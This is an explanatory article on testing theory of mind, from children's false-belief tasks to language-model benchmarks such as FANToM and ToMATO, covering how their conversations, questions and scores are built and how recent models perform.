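# Testing theory of mind in language models with role-played conversations, recorded thoughts and unequal information

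## Mental states, false beliefs and how they are tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, to oneself and others. In an everyday example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman digging through her handbag and supposes that she wants her phone and thinks it is in there. Developmental psychologists have studied this ability since the 1980s, mostly in young children. More recently, computer scientists have adapted the psychologists' tests to find out whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read about people and work out what they believe, want and feel.

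The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a "theory" because we cannot observe mental states directly, and because we can use the ones we infer to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videos of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted, but they conceded that this experiment could not prove it. Sarah had climbed and reached for things all her life, so she might simply have picked the next step in a familiar sequence.

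### The false-belief task

Commentators on the chimpanzee paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more general problem. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains it with an example. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and somebody is looking for food. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict from its location alone that the person will go to the basket, without considering the person's mind. A convincing test therefore needs a character with a false belief, meaning one that does not match the facts.

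Wimmer and Perner (1983) built such a test for children in *Beliefs about beliefs*. Its best-known form is the Sally-Anne task, a simpler version that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) made for children with autism. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Sally and Anne now have different information about where the marble is. This is called information asymmetry, and false-belief tests depend on creating it.

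The possible answers must include the box, where the marble really is, because a child who ignores Sally's mind and answers from his or her own knowledge will say "box". If the only choices were the basket and a cupboard that wasn't in the story, that child could reach the right answer by elimination. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) explain in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* that three-year-olds would split between the two places if they were guessing, but most name the true location, an error known as "reality bias". In Wimmer and Perner's experiment, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this. When the four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's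 first location in only about a fifth of cases.

A test made up entirely of false-belief stories has a different weakness, because a model can answer every question correctly by always naming the place where the object started. Researchers therefore add true-belief questions, which *Think Twice* (2023) defines as questions where Sally's belief about the world is correct. If Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, naming the place where it started is the wrong answer.

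Bloom and German wanted psychologists to stop treating the false-belief task as the measure of theory of mind. To pass it, a child must not only understand belief but also follow two characters, remember two locations and understand exactly what the question means. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task about an outdated photograph, which involves no false beliefs. Yet two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf are more likely to name it and point if their parent was out of the room when it was put there, which suggests some grasp of what the parent knows. Bloom and German concluded that failing a false-belief task may tell us little about a child or an animal, but passing it tells us a good deal. Their conclusion about passing does not carry over easily to language models, because written stories can contain clues that let a model pass without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

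### Beliefs about other people's minds

Ana is moving house, and her friend Ben has offered her his van. She thinks the van is too small, but she has told Ben only that he is kind, so he thinks that she thinks it is big enough. Ana's belief about the van is a first-order mental state, which is what one person thinks, intends, wants, feels or knows. Ben's belief about what Ana thinks is a second-order mental state, a thought about what is in someone else's mind. The nesting can go further, though Premack and Woodruff thought that people become uncomfortable after about four steps.

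Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer tested second-order reasoning in 1985 with a story that psychologists still use. In the version in *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning*, John knows that an ice-cream van has moved from the park to the church. Mary also hears about the move, but John does not know that she has. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park. Both know where the van is, so the only false belief in the story is John's belief about what Mary thinks. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* put this question only to children who had already passed a memory question and a reality question, so that a wrong answer would not just mean that the child had failed to follow the story.

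Children pass such tasks one to three years later than the Sally-Anne task. To find out what goes wrong in between, Arslan and colleagues modified the usual story. In the usual version, Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she does not notice him. Asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, a child should say "drawer". A child who says "toy box" might be naming the chocolate's real location or reporting what Murat believes. In the modified version, their mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand, so each level of reasoning leads to a different answer. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's own belief and 29% matched the real location, so most of these children were reasoning about what Murat believed, but not about what Ayla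 thought he believed.

### Seven categories of mental state

Beliefs are only one kind of mental state that people attribute to each other. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) collected 220 tests from 830 studies of children under six. They sorted what the tests measure into seven categories and 39 narrower abilities, a taxonomy called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS).

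| Category | One of the abilities in it | Share of the 830 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Seeing that a person who missed a move is wrong about where an object is | 75.5% |
| Emotions | Understanding that people may hide what they feel | 23.9% |
| Desires | Understanding that two people may want different things | 21.4% |
| Knowledge | Realising that someone who was not told may not know | 19.6% |
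| Percepts | Working out what another person can see | 11.7% |
| Intentions | Understanding that different intentions can lead to the same action | 4.3% |
| Non-literal communication | Recognising sarcasm or a white lie | 3.6% |

The shares overlap because one study can use several tests, but the research clearly favours beliefs over other mental states. The range of beliefs studied is also narrow. *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (2021) points out that nearly all research on children's understanding of false beliefs concerns objects. Early tests for language models also favoured beliefs.

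Five of the seven categories fit easily into written dialogue: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. A character can state each of them in a sentence with an everyday verb (think, will, want, feel, know). *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from conversations between two language models, covers these five. It leaves out percepts and non-literal communication because these need more than text, are hard to put into words, or both. For example, what someone can see from across a table depends on the layout of the room, and sarcasm often depends on tone of voice. Leaving them out is a practical choice, though, and *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has text questions for all seven categories.

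Ana and Ben can supply an example for each of the five.

| | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ana thinks that the van is too small. | Ben thinks that Ana thinks the van is big enough. |
| Intention | Ana will book a removal firm. | Ben thinks that Ana will ride with him. |
| Desire | Ana wants to turn him down gently. | Ben thinks that Ana wants his help. |
| Emotion | Ana feels awkward. | Ben thinks that Ana feels relieved. |
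| Knowledge | Ana knows that the van broke down last month. | Ben thinks that Ana does not know about the breakdown. |

Ben's second-order beliefs are wrong in every row, but they would have been true if Ana had spoken openly. Shinoda and colleagues use the term "false belief" only for this kind of mistake, a wrong belief about another character's mental state. Sally's mistake about the marble is a false belief in the older, wider sense, but it would not count as one in ToMATO.

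### Language models and multiple-choice benchmarks

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by predicting the text that follows it. A role-playing model is a language model instructed to speak as a particular character, who may have a name, a personality and a private goal. Two role-playing models can hold a conversation by taking turns.

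A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists question formats that include true/false, text completion and free answers. Multiple choice is common because a computer can mark it without judging the wording of an answer. But the mark depends only on which option the model picks, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as a sound inference.

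Chance level is the average score from pure guessing. It is $1/k$ for a question with $k$ options, or 25% with four, so a score of 40% on a four-option test is only 15 percentage points above chance. Scores can also fall below chance. Median accuracy on CogToM's four-option percept questions was only about 20%, probably because the models systematically favored some wrong option, as the three-year-olds did with the box.

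The wrong options are called distractors. If they are implausible, a model can rule them out without reading the story. A model can also exploit superficial differences between the distractors and the right answer. For example, Shinoda and colleagues mention that distractors written by people tend to be shorter than the correct option. Some models also favour a position, such as the first option. Tong and colleagues ran every question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results. They also included distractors that closely resemble the correct answer.

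### From templated stories to conversations

The first false-belief benchmarks for question-answering programs were Sally-Anne stories that a computer assembled from templates. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and Grant, 2018) extended an earlier set from first-order to second-order beliefs. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019), Le, Boureau and Nickel reported that a program could solve the existing tests without any theory of mind, because regularities in the data revealed the answers. They therefore built ToMi, which has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories, with irrelevant sentences added at random. Programs that had done well on the older tests failed on ToMi.

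The scoring also changed with ToMi. Every story comes with questions about where the object is now, where it was at the start, and what each character believes at first and second order, which makes six questions for two characters. A story counts as solved only if all the answers are right, so a program that guessed between two containers each time would solve one story in 64 on average.

Even so, language models soon began to do well on false-belief stories, and researchers disagreed about whether that meant the models had a theory of mind. In Tong and colleagues' results from 22 models, average accuracy on the question types that earlier benchmarks covered clusters between 90% and 100%.

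*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmark makers moved from narrated stories to conversations over the same years. They did so partly for realism and partly to reduce reporting bias, the gap between what happens and what a writer chooses to mention. A narrator mentions what matters to the plot, which in a false-belief story is who saw what. In the story of Murat and Ayla, the narrator says that Ayla does not notice her brother at the window, which a reader would otherwise have to infer. Some narrators even write that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket, so a reader can answer a question about her belief by looking up that sentence. People in conversation seldom describe their own thoughts so directly. When Ana says "that's so kind of you", the reader has to infer what she is thinking. Dialogue can still make for an easy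 test, though, since a speaker can always announce that she is frustrated.

An advantage of templates is that the answer key is certain, because the program that writes a ToMi story tracks every character's beliefs. An ordinary conversation has no such record, so a benchmark maker has to get the answers another way. FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, controls who is present for each part of the conversation. ToMATO has the speakers write down what they are thinking.

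## Unequal access to a conversation in the FANToM benchmark

Sally is wrong about the marble because she was out of the room when Anne moved it. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to conversation. A character leaves a group, the others go on talking, and she comes back without knowing what they said. The tested model reads the whole conversation, so if it answers from everything it has read, it will credit her with facts she never heard. The benchmark has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions.

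### How a character misses part of a conversation

A single language model writes every character's lines. It was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, according to the published paper, but GPT-4 according to the code repository that Kim and colleagues maintain. A program gives the model a list of who is present, a topic, such as pets, and several subtopics, such as breeds and favourite foods. Two or three strangers begin the conversation, and when the subtopic changes, the program picks people at random to leave or join, with up to five taking part at once. Anyone who leaves gets one of 64 ready-made excuses, such as a coffee break or a delivery, and the model has to write the departure into the dialogue. When someone returns, the prompt includes an instruction not to mention details of the earlier conversation. Without it, a returning character could easily refer to something she had not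 heard, since the same model writes everyone's lines.

Next, GPT-4 compares the two parts and lists what the others said while the character was away and did not repeat after she returned. From this list it writes three factual questions. Each question gets two answers, one based on the part she missed and one based only on the part she attended. Paid annotators then checked the conversations and the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and Kim and colleagues removed the question sets the annotators marked as wrong, about 8.6% of the total.

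### One missed fact, six kinds of question

In one FANToM conversation, Kailey leaves Linda, David and Sally to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. Kailey comes back and asks what they are discussing, but nobody mentions the breed again. FANToM has one question about the fact Kailey missed, to check whether the tested model has followed the conversation, and six kinds of question about what the characters believe or know.

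| Question | Answer format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: what breed is Linda's dog? | Free | A golden retriever |
| Belief: what breed would Kailey think it is? | Free | Kailey does not know |
| Belief: the same question | Two options | Kailey does not know (the wrong option is that she believes it is a golden retriever) |
| Who can answer the fact question? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
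| Can this character answer it? | Yes or no, for each character | Yes for those three, no for Kailey |
| Who has access to the information that Linda has a golden retriever? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does this character have access to it? | Yes or no, for each character | Yes for those three, no for Kailey |

A model asked who can answer the fact question must first find the answer and then work out who heard it. The access questions include the answer, so the model only has to work out who heard it. Everything else in the table depends on who was there when Linda named the breed.

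A program marks the free-form answers to belief questions by measuring how close they are in meaning to each of the two options. By design, the wrong option shares more words with the conversation than the right one does, so a model that copies the most relevant passage will fail.

Kailey doesn't know about the dog but has no false belief about it, and many FANToM items are like this. In others, the character picks up a misleading clue after returning. In one, while Gina is away, Anna tells Sabrina that she got through hard CrossFit sessions by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina comes back as the talk turns to playlists and hears Anna say that upbeat songs energize her. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs.

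Some belief questions are second-order, such as what Linda thinks Kailey believes about the breed. Children find these harder than first-order questions, but GPT-4 got 66.7% of them right in 2023, compared with 63.8% of the first-order ones. Second-order questions in FANToM often require little extra reasoning. For example, if Linda saw Kailey leave, the answer is that Kailey does not know, which is also the answer to the first-order question of what Kailey believes.

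### The "All" score

Kim and colleagues use the term "illusory theory of mind" for cases where a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. For example, a model might correctly pick "Kailey does not know" but then include Kailey in the list of people who can answer the question. The "All" score is meant to detect this. It gives a model credit for a fact only if the model correctly answers every type of question about that fact, apart from the free-response belief question. A stricter version, All*, includes that question too. ToMi already scored whole stories in this way, but FANToM tests the same piece of knowledge in several formats.

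People did about equally well in every format they tried, scoring 93.8% on the two-option belief questions and 90.6% on both kinds of list. This supports the idea that someone who has kept track of who was present can handle any of these formats. But a mistake in one format does not necessarily mean that correct answers in the others were luck. List answers get no partial credit, and according to *Mind Your Theory* (2024), some belief questions are confusing because they ask what a character believes when the intended answer is that she has no belief on the matter.

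### Scores from 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 had the best "All" score of the models that Kim and colleagues tested without extra help, at 12.3%, while people scored 87.5%. It answered 73.3% of the two-option belief questions correctly, but only 37.8% of the questions asking for a list of who could answer and 36.4% of those asking for a list of who had access. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, raised its "All" score to 26.6%. The hosted version of GPT-4 also changed between June and October. When the researchers tested it again in October under the same version number, it scored 4.1% without chain of thought.

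They also trained a much smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, on part of the benchmark and tested it on conversations about other topics. It scored 93.4% on the two-option belief questions, matching people, but only 53.7% on "All". The belief questions may have been easy to learn because the right option is so often that the character does not know.

In *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, a summary for general readers, Kim (2023) concluded that this capacity had "not yet emerged in any manner". The gap between people and models was certainly large, but the human score is a rough estimate. Eleven student volunteers answered 32 question sets, one student per set, and their 87.5% score represents 28 of those sets. With so few sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer chances to make mistakes because they were not asked the yes/no questions, which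 the researchers considered redundant after the lists.

Newer models did no better at first. In the results that Kim and colleagues later added to their repository, GPT-4o scored 2.0% on "All" and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.2%. Claude 3 Opus chose the right belief option 79.2% of the time, yet only 0.8% of its lists of who had access were correct. On control conversations, where nobody missed anything, 96.9% of those lists were correct. Perhaps it named everyone each time, but it may also have written something like "Linda, David and Sally know, but Kailey does not", which an automatic marker that searches for names could count as including Kailey.

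### The 2026 rerun

In June 2026, Lukas Frei ran part of FANToM on some of the strongest models at the time. GPT-5.5 scored highest on "All", with 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Like GPT-4 in 2023, the models were much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something.

The 67.4% score is hard to compare with the 12.3% from 2023 for two reasons. The first is that the two scores cover different mixes of questions. Frei used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the benchmark's mix of facts that a character missed and facts that everyone heard (the controls). The 2023 figure covers only missed facts, which are far harder. GPT-4o scored 2.0% on those sets and 45.5% on the controls. If a quarter of a sample were controls, GPT-4o would score about 13% overall with no change in its ability.

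The grader also changed, from the original text-matching rules to a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano. The model can handle a sentence that names Kailey only to exclude her, so it should correct some unfair marks, but it can also make mistakes. Nobody has regraded the 2023 answers this way or tested people on the new sample.

Even so, these changes cannot plausibly explain the whole rise. If a quarter of the sets were controls and GPT-5.5 solved every one, it would still have solved about 57% of the sets with missed facts. That is well above GPT-4's 26.6% with chain of thought. This is probably the fairer comparison, because current models usually reason before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also found that models trained to reason had their clearest lead on FANToM, and suggested that the other models' inconsistency lowers their scores more when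 every answer must be right.

#### What the models got wrong

Some failures were the kind that FANToM is meant to find. In one conversation, Josue tells the others that volunteer work in an Ecuadorian village made him rethink what matters to him. Nathaniel arrives afterwards and talks about an experience of his own. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about the volunteer work in Ecuador because Josue had told the group.

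GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake of not crediting a character with knowledge unless the character confirmed it aloud. In Frei's example, Tatianna tells a group how she has used her difficulties to help other people, and Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash hears both remarks, but GPT-5.5 required a more explicit sign of what Cash believed. This caution leads models to leave people out of lists of who knows something. In 2023, models more often included people who did not know, although chain of thought already led most of them to wrongly include fewer people and wrongly leave out more.

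In another item, the answer key is doubtful. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina does not know about the tradition, since she was not there when he described it. The tested model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. This reading is reasonable and arguably better than the key's. The generating model probably confused the two characters' names. The key is based only on who was present, without regard to what Collin says.

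A reader who commented on the rerun thought the problem might be wider, because the benchmark assumes a single correct picture of the participants, based on who had access to what. A model might instead organise the conversation around, for instance, who people seem to be or what role they play, and answer consistently from that picture. Frei agreed that this was a competing explanation and suggested that benchmarks should examine a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The explanation fits the Nina item well but explains little about the Ecuador one, where nothing in the story suggests that Nathaniel had heard about the trip. Without a count of the doubtful items, it is hard to say what score a perfect reader would get. Some of the errors people made in 2023 may also have come from the answer key.

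### How RecToM reaches 97.5%

In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure on FANToM. Their method, RecToM, makes a language model work out each character's view of events before it answers. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 answered 97.5% of 324 belief questions correctly, compared with 88.0% with ordinary chain of thought.

For Kailey and the dog, the method would work roughly as follows. The model first turns each line of dialogue into short symbolic facts. It treats arrivals and departures as changes to the scene, and remarks as momentary events that can change what a listener believes. It then goes through the sequence from Kailey's position, removing whatever she could not observe and carrying forward what she last believed. Her version never includes the breed, so the model can answer from the final state of that version, as it would an ordinary factual question.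 For a question about what Linda thinks Kailey believes, it builds Linda's version first and then derives Kailey's from it. The method uses about 8,700 tokens (pieces of words) per question, compared with 900 for chain of thought. Some of the remaining errors occur when somebody hears only the end of a discussion and the model treats that person as having heard all of it.

RecToM's score and GPT-5.5's 67.4% measure different things. Lei and colleagues used only the two-option belief questions, on which guessing gives 50%, and did not ask for lists of who knew a fact. They scored each question separately, whereas on "All" a single wrong name or "yes" makes the whole set count as wrong.

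Joint scoring alone can account for a large difference. For each fact, FANToM has on average two belief questions, two list questions and nearly eight yes/no questions, so "All" requires about 12 correct answers. If a model gets each answer right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, its expected "All" score is $p^{12}$. For $p = 0.975$ this is about 74%, so a model that answers 97.5% of individual questions correctly could still score close to GPT-5.5 on "All". Real errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations, which would make the joint score higher than the formula predicts.

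Pairs of questions show the effect on a smaller scale. *ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) pairs a question about a fact that a character heard with one about a fact that the same character missed. A model that always answers "does not know" gets half of these questions right but no complete pair. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, got 84.5% of the single belief questions right and 70.0% of the pairs, which is close to the result expected if its errors on the two questions were independent.

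Scores fall much further on All*, which adds the free-response questions. In *CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-35B scored 8.0% with its reasoning mode switched off. The paper's method, which labels each line with the characters who heard it and combines several answers, raised this to 28.0%. By comparison, a somewhat smaller model from the same family got 89.8% of the two-option belief questions right with RecToM.

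| Source | Model | What must be right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with RecToM | One two-option belief question | 97.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B with RecToM | One two-option belief question | 89.8% |
| Wang and Zang | Kimi K3 | Two belief questions, on a fact heard and a fact missed | 70.0% |
| Frei | GPT-5.5 | Every question in a set ("All"), with some sets where nobody missed anything | 67.4% |
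| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B, no reasoning mode | Every question in a set, including free responses (All*) | 8.0% |

RecToM also suits FANToM because the benchmark has a simple rule for who knows what. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), which added labels to FANToM for who perceives each line, treats a character as hearing everything said between joining and leaving. A model that accurately tracks arrivals and departures can therefore answer most of the questions. The rule is less reliable outside the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a character who is in the room but asleep, and people who are awake also mishear things or stop listening. Being present also doesn't tell people what others are thinking. If Linda secretly regretted getting the dog, David and Sally could hear every word she said and still not know it. ToMATO uses hidden thoughts of this kind to create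 its information asymmetry.

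## How ToMATO generates conversations with recorded thoughts

In ToMATO, two role-playing models hold a conversation, and each writes down a thought in brackets before it speaks. A program deletes the thought before passing the line on, so the other model never sees it. The tested model then reads only the spoken lines and has to work out what the characters were thinking, with the deleted thoughts serving as the answer key. In one conversation, Liam has noticed that Ethan, a friend of many years, is distant, and Ethan eventually admits that his restaurant is doing badly.

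Shinoda and colleagues point out that recording real people and asking them to note their thoughts would be expensive and raise privacy problems, and that people do not always report accurately on their own minds.

### Scenarios and private goals from SOTOPIA

ToMATO takes its characters and situations from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a platform where language models, and sometimes people, play characters who each want something from a conversation. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. Both characters know this, but neither knows the other's goal. The buyer wants to pay $80, and the seller wants to get $90.

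GPT-4 wrote 90 scenarios of this kind and 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality, moral values and a secret. The researchers checked the scenarios by hand and chose five suitable pairs of characters for each one, giving 450 tasks. Characters who are friends, relatives or partners see each other's whole profile except the secret, while strangers see none of it.

SOTOPIA tests how well a model acts in a social situation and has no questions about what the characters are thinking. The characters talk, gesture or act for up to 20 turns, and then human or GPT-4 judges score each one on seven dimensions, such as whether it reached its goal, kept its secret and stayed on good terms with the other. On the 20 hardest tasks, people scored about 6 out of 10 for reaching their goals, and GPT-4 scored 4.85. In one negotiation, GPT-4 played a buyer with a target price of $454 and sometimes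 opened with that offer, so further haggling could only raise the price above its target. People playing the same buyer opened at $400. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) extended the platform to long series of interactions, and models with a simple memory became worse at reaching their goals as the series went on.

ToMATO uses SOTOPIA's scenarios, characters and private goals, but not its scoring. It also simplifies what the characters know about each other. Each character learns the other's name, age and occupation, even if they are strangers, but ToMATO leaves out their secrets and moral values.

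### Personality prompts

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. In ToMATO, it contains both characters' names, ages and occupations, the scenario, and the goal and personality of the character the model plays. It also tells the model to think in one sentence before speaking, to have different thoughts in different turns, and to say only a sentence or two at a time.

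The personality description uses the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Each character is high or low on each trait, according to their SOTOPIA profile, and the prompt describes them with one adjective per trait. For example, a character might be closed, conscientious, introversive, agreeable and stable.

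Five traits with two levels each allow 32 combinations, and ToMATO uses 15 of them. All eight combinations with high conscientiousness have low neuroticism, and five of the seven with low conscientiousness have high neuroticism. Every neurotic character is therefore also low in conscientiousness, so if a model did badly on questions about neurotic characters, their low conscientiousness could be the reason.

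#### Whether the prompts changed the characters

Shinoda and colleagues tested whether the adjectives had any effect. They compared pairs of conversations in which a character's personality differed in only one trait, and asked judges in which conversation the character was, for instance, more agreeable. The judges could also answer "neither". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged 80 pairs for each trait, and human annotators judged 15.

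| Trait | Judged as intended by GPT-4o mini | Judged as intended by people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Extraversion | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Agreeableness | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Neuroticism | 82.5% | 73.3% |

The prompts usually worked for four of the traits, but conscientiousness came through less clearly. The human figure of 60% means nine correct judgments out of only 15 pairs, which could easily happen by chance if people were simply picking one of the two conversations.

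The characters' word choice supports the overall result. Neurotic characters often used "worried" in their thoughts, and stable ones often used "happy". However, the comparison covered the characters' thoughts as well as their speech, while a tested model is given only the speech, without the personality description, scenario or goals. A trait may therefore be less obvious in the tested model's input than these percentages suggest.

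### Inner Speech prompting

A language model works by continuing a text, so Shinoda and colleagues can control what kind of thought a character has by having the program write the first words of the reply. If the reply starts with an opening bracket and "I feel", for example, the model has to finish a sentence about its character's feelings before it closes the bracket and speaks. This technique, which they call Inner Speech prompting, uses ten openings, two for each of the five mental states.

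| Mental state | First-order opening | Second-order opening |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | (I think | (I think that he thinks |
| Intention | (I will | (I think that he will |
| Desire | (I want | (I think that he wants |
| Emotion | (I feel | (I think that he feels |
| Knowledge | (I know | (I think that he knows |

The second-order openings have "she" instead of "he" when the other character is a woman, and Shinoda and colleagues also list versions with "they".

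Each conversation uses one row of the table. In the released code, the character who speaks first always gets the first-order opening, and the other character always gets the second-order one. So all of Liam's thoughts begin "I feel", and all of Ethan's begin "I think that he feels". Shinoda and colleagues later compared Liam's recorded feelings with Ethan's guesses about them to find false beliefs.

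A drawback of this arrangement is that whether a thought is first-order or second-order depends on who speaks first. If models find Ethan's thoughts harder to infer, the cause may be that they are second-order, or it may be his role in the scenario. For example, if the first speaker usually wants a favour, that speaker's thoughts may be easier to guess for that reason alone.

ToMATO also classifies each thought by its opening words, so whatever follows "I know" counts as knowledge, even if the character is only guessing. In ordinary usage, people can know only what is true, so some of the "knowledge" in ToMATO may be confident belief.

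### How each character thinks and speaks

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in April 2024, plays both characters, with a separate system prompt and record of the conversation for each. Shinoda and colleagues chose it partly because anyone can download it and keep using the same version. Results from hosted models are hard to reproduce because companies keep changing the models, as happened with GPT-4 during the FANToM tests, and eventually withdraw the old ones.

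Shinoda and colleagues describe the process with two formulas, one for each speaker:

$$u_i^A,\; m_i^{A,T_1} \sim \pi_A\left(u, m \mid p_{SY}^A,\; C_{1:i-1},\; p_{IS}^{T_1}\right)$$

$$u_i^B,\; m_i^{B,T_2} \sim \pi_B\left(u, m \mid p_{SY}^B,\; C_{1:i-1},\; u_i^A,\; p_{IS}^{T_2}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the first speaker (Liam) and $B$ the second (Ethan), $u_i$ is what a character says in turn $i$, and $m_i$ is the thought that goes with it. $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the models playing the two characters. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the thought and the line at random, according to the probabilities it gives to different continuations. Those probabilities depend on everything to the right of the vertical bar:

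- $p_{SY}$ is the character's own system prompt, including the goal and personality.
- $C_{1:i-1}$ is everything that both characters have said in earlier turns, without the thoughts.
- $p_{IS}$ is the opening of the thought. $T$ stands for the type of mental state, and the numbers 1 and 2 for first and second order.

Ethan's formula has one more item, $u_i^A$, because he speaks after Liam and has heard Liam's latest line. It includes neither Liam's thought, $m_i^A$, nor Liam's system prompt, so Ethan can learn about Liam's feelings and goals only from what Liam says.

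Unlike the formulas, the released code also gives each character a record of his own earlier thoughts. By his fourth turn, Liam can see his three earlier thoughts, while Ethan still sees none of them. This is more realistic, since people usually remember what they were just thinking.

The thought comes before the line, so the model can base what it says on what it has just thought. In symbols, the probability of the pair splits into two steps:

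$$\pi_A(u, m \mid \cdot) = \pi_A(m \mid \cdot)\;\pi_A(u \mid m, \cdot)$$

The dot stands for the prompt, the dialogue and the opening. The model first samples a thought, then a line of dialogue that may depend on it. The line can give the tested model evidence about the thought, because a character who has just had an annoyed thought is more likely to sound annoyed. But if a character hides a feeling completely, as when Liam thinks something unkind and then says something warm, even a careful reader may be unable to infer the thought.

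### How the program hides the thoughts

Before the other character's turn, a program deletes any text between an opening and a closing bracket, so only the spoken line goes into that character's record of the conversation.

A model might ignore the format, for example by leaving out a closing bracket or adding a stage direction such as "(smiles)" to its speech. A later step therefore checks that every turn consists of one thought in brackets followed by one line in quotation marks. If any turn fails, no questions are made from that conversation.

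### The number of conversations and lines

Shinoda and colleagues write that they took 160 scenarios from SOTOPIA, 20 from each of its eight sources, and used five pairs of characters for each scenario, which gives 800 conversations. Seven of the sources are existing datasets, on topics such as haggling over second-hand goods, finding a mutual friend and persuading someone to give to charity, and the eighth is a set of scenarios written by hand. But they write that they repeated the conversation for every mental state, scenario and pair. With five mental states, that would make 4,000 conversations instead of 800.

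The code that Shinoda and colleagues released explains the difference. It lists 160 combinations of a scenario and a pair of characters, and runs each combination once for each of five mental states (belief, intention, desire, emotion and knowledge). This gives 800 conversations.

This also makes it doubtful that there were 160 different scenarios. Zhou and colleagues created only 90, and *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), a later project on the same platform, gives the same number. The figures would fit if ToMATO used 32 scenarios, four from each source, with five pairs per scenario. That is only a guess, because the list does not show which scenario each combination belongs to.

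Using the same combinations for every mental state makes comparisons between mental states fairer. If models score higher on desire questions than on knowledge questions, easier scenarios cannot be the reason. But the benchmark is less varied than 800 conversations would suggest, since the same two people meet in the same situation five times. Those five conversations are also generated separately, so ToMATO never records what a character believes, wants and feels at the same moment.

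Each character has seven turns, because Shinoda and colleagues found that longer conversations became repetitive. That makes 14 lines, but they report an average of 16 because the code also places two fixed greetings ("Hi!" and "Hi, how are you?") at the start of every transcript. The greetings have no thoughts attached, so ToMATO has no questions about them.

### From thoughts to questions

Each of the 14 generated lines leads to one question, which quotes the line and asks about the thought behind it. A question about emotions might ask how Liam feels when he says the line, or how Ethan thinks Liam feels. A question about intentions asks what a character will do. A program writes the questions from templates and makes the correct option by changing the thought from "I feel" to "He feels".

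The tested model gets the whole conversation each time, including everything said after the quoted line. Later lines can help, for instance if Liam eventually says he was annoyed, but they can also mislead, because his mood may have changed by then.

The three distractors are thoughts that the same character had at other turns of the conversation. Every character has seven thoughts, so the program picks three at random from the other six. The code requires at least four different thoughts from a character to fill the four options.

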